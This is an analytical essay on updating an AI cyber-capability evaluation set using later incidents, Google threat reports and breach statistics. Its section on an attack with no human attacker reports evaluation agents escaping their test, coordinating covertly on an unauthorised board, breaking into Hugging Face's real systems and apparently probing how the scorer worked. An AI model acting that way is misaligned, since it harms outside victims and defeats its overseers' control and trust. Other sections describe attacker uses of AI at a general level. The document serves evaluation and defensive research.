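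A single score is most useful for following models over time, as long as the chains and weights stay fixed. A row for each chain is better for deciding what to do about a particular model. Each row can give the completion rate for the model alone, the rate when a person does the steps the attacker could manage, the human hours involved, the defences that were active and the cost compared with the baseline. A hospital worried about ransomware can then read the ransomware row, whatever weight someone else has given it.

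## Checking the set against later attacks

The evaluator chose the archetypes, predicted bottlenecks and weights using attacks that had already happened, so later attacks can test those choices. The evaluator codes new incidents by the same rules as the old ones, then checks which fit an archetype and whether AI helped at the steps where the evaluator expected it to.

### How to run the check

Before new incidents occur, the evaluator should write down a definition of each archetype, the steps where AI ought to help most, and what would count as a miss. Otherwise almost any attack could be counted as fitting the set. Most intrusions involve running a program on somebody's computer, so someone classifying attacks loosely could label nearly any new one "malware". In the DeepMind survey, every phase of the kill chain was a bottleneck in at least two of the thirteen attacks, so someone could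 claim that the survey had predicted the use of AI in any phase.

The evaluator then picks incidents by a fixed rule, such as every confirmed case in two named annual reports, and gives them to a coder who hasn't seen the predictions. One useful result is the share of incidents whose goal and main method match an archetype. Another is the share of AI-assisted steps that fall in the predicted phases, which the evaluator should compare with chance. Suppose 26 of 40 AI-assisted steps fall in those phases. If those phases contain half of all steps in the incidents, about 20 would fall there by chance.

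Counting AI-assisted steps matters here because "AI-enabled" may soon describe every attack. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, made a similar claim about attackers in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

### What changed between Google's reports

Google's AI Threat Tracker, a series of reports on attackers' use of AI, provides later cases for checking DeepMind's 2025 set. In the September 2026 edition, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. In the 16 November edition, it described attackers automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

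The evidence came from an exposed server where an attacker was preparing attacks. It hosted a system called exploit_agent, which connected several language models. When the makers of a popular web application released a patch, the system compared the old and new code, inferred which flaw the patch fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it.

In May, Google had already seen an attacker use AI to help find a flaw and write an exploit. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*) that exploit_agent was the first example Google had identified of an attacker automating discovery, exploit writing and the break-in. The change, then, was that no person had to act between those three tasks.

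Journal de l'Économie's *Un seuil important a été dépassé* describes attackers handing AI the whole process, from finding the flaw to exploiting it. Exploitation is the fourth of the kill chain's seven stages, so this is a smaller change than "fully autonomous attacks" suggests. The server also held scripts for exploring a network and guessing passwords, but the published accounts don't show that the agents ran them by themselves. Google expected simple attacks to need almost no human involvement within one to three months, and sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to appear within three to six. An evaluator can record those forecasts and check the later one in May 2027.

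Two headlines about the November report seem to contradict each other because they describe different parts of an attack. NDTV ran *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, and Infosecurity Magazine ran *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Someone who coded the case from the headlines alone would get it wrong, whichever one they used.

The evidence that exploit_agent succeeded is also incomplete. Investigators found stolen data on the server, but NDTV notes that Google doesn't explicitly tie the data to an exploit that the system wrote. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* adds that Google gives no total for successful intrusions, and that Russian comments in a configuration file, one of which called the system a pilot, don't reliably show where the operator came from. Under the rules for accepting records, the server is good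 evidence that an attacker automated these steps. The public evidence that the agents got into a particular victim's systems is weaker, although Vanderlee's description implies that Google believes they did.

### Coding Google's cases

The table compares seven cases from the two reports with DeepMind's seven archetypes. An attack gets a match only if its main method fits.

| Case | Edition | Matching archetype | Where AI helped |
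|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour credential theft | September | None clear | Scanning, changing addresses, harvesting |
| Server holding 23,800 stolen secrets | September | None clear | Probably reconnaissance |
| Chinese-linked group's attack pipeline | September | Phishing, in part | Writing exploits and false messages, fixing errors |
| exploit_agent | November | None, unless the flaw allowed SQL injection or cross-site scripting | Finding flaws, writing and running exploits |
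| PaperCut print-software campaign | November | None | Possibly testing flaws and listing targets |
| Tampered AI coding tools | November | Malware | None shown |
| Stolen computing power | Both | None | None shown |

Only one of the later attacks fits the set well, and nobody has shown that AI helped the attackers in it. An archetype for known, unpatched flaws would cover exploit_agent and PaperCut. It might also cover the six-hour theft and the server of stolen secrets, if the attackers exploited flaws to collect the credentials. An evaluator could have identified this gap from breach data without waiting for Google's reports.

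The PaperCut row is marked "possibly" because accounts of the evidence differ. Information Age describes attackers using language models to test known flaws, compile target lists and attack hundreds of organisations. Cybersecurity360 reports only signs that the attackers may have used AI to speed up their preparation. Until someone publishes the evidence, an evaluator should count the intrusions but treat AI's role as an unconfirmed lead.

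An evaluator can't calculate a coverage rate for DeepMind's set from these seven cases, because Google writes about what is new and is most likely to leave out attacks that fit an old archetype. The cases can reveal gaps in the set, but deciding whether phishing should stay in it requires a sample of ordinary breaches. It would also help if that sample came from a source other than Google, since DeepMind used Google's records to choose the set.

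### AI tools as a way in and as loot

The two cases with no evidence of AI assistance still matter to an evaluator. In attacks on cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe, a suspected North Korean group changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so that starting it also installed a backdoor. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that the group also named its access tokens after Microsoft Copilot to disguise its movement through the network. Neither tactic shows uplift, but a realistic test network should now include AI coding tools, because real companies have them and attackers target them.

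In the thefts of computing power, attackers break into an organisation's cloud account and run AI models at its expense. In one case reported by SecurityBrief US, the intruder got in with an exposed access token, turned on the victim's AI services and requested more graphics hardware. Help Net Security reports that criminals resell the access, and that fraudulent charges have passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases.

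Google considers the cost of good models and computing power one of the main barriers to attackers' use of AI. Attackers can lower that cost by buying stolen access, so an evaluator who assumes they pay the normal price may overestimate the cost of an attack. In the five-step example from the last section, where the model cost $50 per attempt, a success cost about $760 with the model alone and $150 with an hour of human help. If the gang buys stolen access and the model costs $5 per attempt, a success costs about $76 with the model alone and $84 with the same human help. At the lower price, repeated failures by the model cost the gang less, so it has less reason to keep a person involved.

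Stolen access can also cause errors in the catalogues. When an AI company finds malicious requests coming from a hijacked account, the name and payment details on the account may be the victim's, so investigators could mistake one gang with twenty stolen accounts for twenty separate customers.

### Did AI help where DeepMind expected?

In DeepMind's survey, weaponization and reconnaissance were the most common bottlenecks, and AI appears most clearly at those two stages in the Google cases. AI wrote exploits for exploit_agent and the Chinese-linked group, and managed the scanning in the six-hour theft. Google Threat Intelligence Group had already reported productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development in its February 2026 tracker.

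Rodriguez and colleagues also concluded in 2025 that AI was giving attackers more speed, scale and throughput without enabling disruptive change. That conclusion has held up quite well. Google's November report describes intrusions that work the same way as before, except that attackers exploit known weaknesses much faster and against more victims.

Their expectation that AI could greatly help attackers stay hidden has been less accurate so far. Attackers have adopted ARTEX and other penetration-testing frameworks, which coordinate several AI agents during an intrusion. The FBI has warned that attackers have used ARTEX against banks, hospitals, government bodies and other organisations since at least August 2026. Google found that these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving defenders plenty of traces.

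Dropping the evasion tests because of this would be a mistake. Investigators find noisy attacks more easily, so a group that used AI to hide well might not be in the report. The agents in the six-hour theft also changed internet addresses by themselves, and Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier.

One of the clearest changes is that AI now decides some of the next steps in an attack. No one could have predicted this from the survey, because it covered the effort each phase took and didn't count those decisions as a phase. For the next check, an evaluator should predict who or what will choose each step, as well as where AI will save the most work.

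### An attack with no human attacker

Google's cases all have a person behind them, but no human attacker directed the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation when its agents broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's real systems. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the attack of 11 to 13 July to a swarm of these agents. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably involved.

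METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

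A threat model built only from human misuse would omit this attack. No malicious customer was involved, so a catalogue of banned accounts couldn't include it. The usual definition of uplift doesn't apply either, because it compares an attacker using AI with the same person working without it, and this attack had no human attacker. The evaluator can still code the steps in ATT&CK, but has to record the model as the attacker and list "understand the scorer" as a possible goal.

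This threat also requires different tests. In an ordinary capability test, the evaluator tells a model to attack and measures how far it gets. Here, the evaluator needs to test whether the model goes after forbidden targets, as OpenAI later did with Astra. Testing one agent at a time wouldn't be enough, because hundreds of agents shared information in the Hugging Face attack.

Journal de l'Économie treats the July escape and a September case involving American government websites as laboratory accidents, unlike exploit_agent, which somebody built to attack. Evaluators should report separate results for these two kinds of threat, because a low rate of unauthorised attacks doesn't make a model any less useful to a criminal. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* makes the related point that misbehaving agents shouldn't distract people from the human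 hackers benefiting from AI.

### Where the price-index comparison breaks down

DeepMind based its "basket" of attacks on the way statisticians measure inflation, which is to price the same collection of goods every month and track the change in its total cost. The DeepMind team similarly wanted to measure how much AI changes the cost of a typical collection of attacks.

A price index with fixed weights doesn't account for changes in what people buy. If beef becomes expensive and chicken doesn't, many households buy more chicken, so an index that keeps last year's quantities overstates the rise in their cost of living. With attacks, the main concern is falling costs. Attackers switch to whichever attacks become cheaper, so an index with fixed weights understates how much AI has helped them.

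Suppose a gang has $10,000 and spends it on five successful attacks of kind A and five of kind B, at $1,000 each. AI then cuts the cost of B to $200, while A still costs $1,000. The original ten attacks would now cost $6,000, so the index falls by 40 percent. With $10,000, the gang could now carry out about 17 attacks in the old proportions, or 50 if it switched entirely to B.

Something similar may be happening with patched flaws. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's explanation that language models are especially effective on these flaws because the attacker can concentrate on a few sources, such as the two versions of the code and the release notes. Looking for an unknown flaw requires a much broader search. Disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, while zero-day exploits rose from an average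 of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026 before jumping to 22 in August. These figures are consistent with attackers moving towards the easier work, but they don't prove it, since defenders also use AI to find flaws and each disclosure gives attackers something new to exploit. The August figure is also a good reason not to give zero-days less weight yet.

Rodriguez and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They expected attackers to adapt as costs changed, and described the basket as "dynamic and evolving". Updating the basket keeps it current, but can also raise a model's score when the model hasn't improved. If attackers switch to a different kind of attack and the evaluator gives that kind more weight, an old model that was always good at it will look more dangerous than it did last year. In one sense it is more dangerous, but its abilities haven't changed. The evaluator should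 therefore publish one score with fixed weights, to compare models, and another with current weights, to estimate the present threat.

### When to change the set

Evaluators can't compare scores over time if they revise the set after every alarming report, but they will be testing old attacks if they wait for certainty. The rules below are one workable compromise.

- *Scheduled review.* Recode a new sample of incidents once a year, on a date fixed in advance. Decide on any changes before seeing how the newest models would score under them.
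- *Early review.* Start one when two independent sources confirm a kind of attack that fits no archetype, when a model clearly gets past a bottleneck, or when a new kind of attacker appears. A single source is enough if it has provider logs or recovered files.
- *Frozen core.* Keep perhaps two-thirds of the tests and their scoring unchanged for three years. Use the rest for new attacks. Keep the core private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

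The September tracker alone probably wouldn't have triggered a review, because the method of harvesting in its main case was unclear. The recovered exploit_agent server would have triggered one, and so would the Hugging Face case, because it involved a new kind of attacker. The Hugging Face review should lead to a separate set of tests, since no reweighting of the seven archetypes would cover that attacker.

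Forecasts and large numbers of unverified claims shouldn't prompt changes to the evaluation set. After two flaws in the programming language PHP were patched on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared online. They were probably written by AI, and they didn't work. An evaluator who counted published exploits would have recorded a large increase in a capability that nobody had demonstrated.

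When the set changes, the evaluator needs one model's score on both versions to connect them. Say completing the old set costs an attacker 60 percent as much with model X as without AI, and completing the new set costs 45 percent as much. With the next model, Y, the new set's figure falls to 30 percent. That is two-thirds of X's figure, so Y's linked score on the old scale is 60 × 30 / 45 = 40 percent. Linking assumes that Y would have improved on X by the same proportion on the old set. The evaluator can use the frozen core to check part of that assumption, at least until the best models pass every test in it.

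### What a surge in breaches should change

In October 2026 many security firms became so busy that they turned victims away. Reuters surveyed 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms about this, and Newsbomb's *Αυξάνονται ραγδαία οι κυβερνοεπιθέσεις με τη βοήθεια AI* dates the results to 30 November. Most reported large increases in breaches, many between 30 and 100 percent, according to *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, a Reuters article in The Business Times.

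| Firm | What it reported for October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many calls from regular customers for response teams | Not stated |
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than twice as many incidents | Its 2026 average |
| Kroll | 72 percent increase | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | 60 percent increase | October 2025 |
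| Rapid7 | 41 percent more incidents, with severe ones level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27 percent increase | October 2025 |
| Sophos | No change in incidents, 23 percent more billable hours | October 2025 for incidents |
| Huntress | No change in incidents | October 2025 |

An average of these figures would be a poor basis for raising every weight, because the firms counted different things over different periods. Requests for help can also rise faster than attacks, since a victim whom one firm turns away may call three others. Even a perfect count of the increase wouldn't determine the weights, because they are shares and would stay the same if every kind of attack doubled.

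The surge may also have changed which attacks get recorded. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant said firms were giving priority to customers with existing contracts and turning down most of the organisations that approached them, according to Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. Suppose attackers normally hit 100 organisations with contracts and 100 without, and investigators take 80 cases from the first group and 40 from the second. Attacks then double, but investigators can handle only 150 cases, so they take 140 from organisations with contracts and 10 from the rest. Recorded cases rise by only 25 percent, and the share from organisations without contracts falls from 33 to 7 percent because investigators turn more of them away. An evaluator who updated the weights from these records would shift the tests away from victims like the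 furniture retailer.

Rapid7's answer is more useful because it separates minor attacks from severe ones. If 95 minor attacks cost $20,000 each and five severe ones cost $1 million each, the harm totals $6.9 million. If the number of minor attacks then rises to 136 while the number of severe ones stays at five, the total number of attacks rises by 41 percent but the harm rises by only 12 percent. In that case, the evaluator should raise the estimated number of attempts at minor attacks and keep the estimated damage per attack the same.

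The survey is a good reason to start an early review. The evaluator could ask several of the firms to break down their October cases by method, severity and type of victim, and to say how many requests they refused. If the same kind of attack has come to make up a larger share of cases at firms with different customers, and the increase lasts another quarter, the weights should change. Separately, most of the firms saw a surge that many people in the industry attribute to AI agents, but a monthly total can't show which steps the agents carried out.

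In one story from the survey, Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said that an American company had given in to a ransomware gang, but the gang replied that it was too busy to take the payment and would come back when it had capacity. It's a single anecdote, but it suggests that this gang could break into companies faster than it could collect from them. A test of exploitation alone would miss that limit on collection and the danger of a model that could handle the negotiations.
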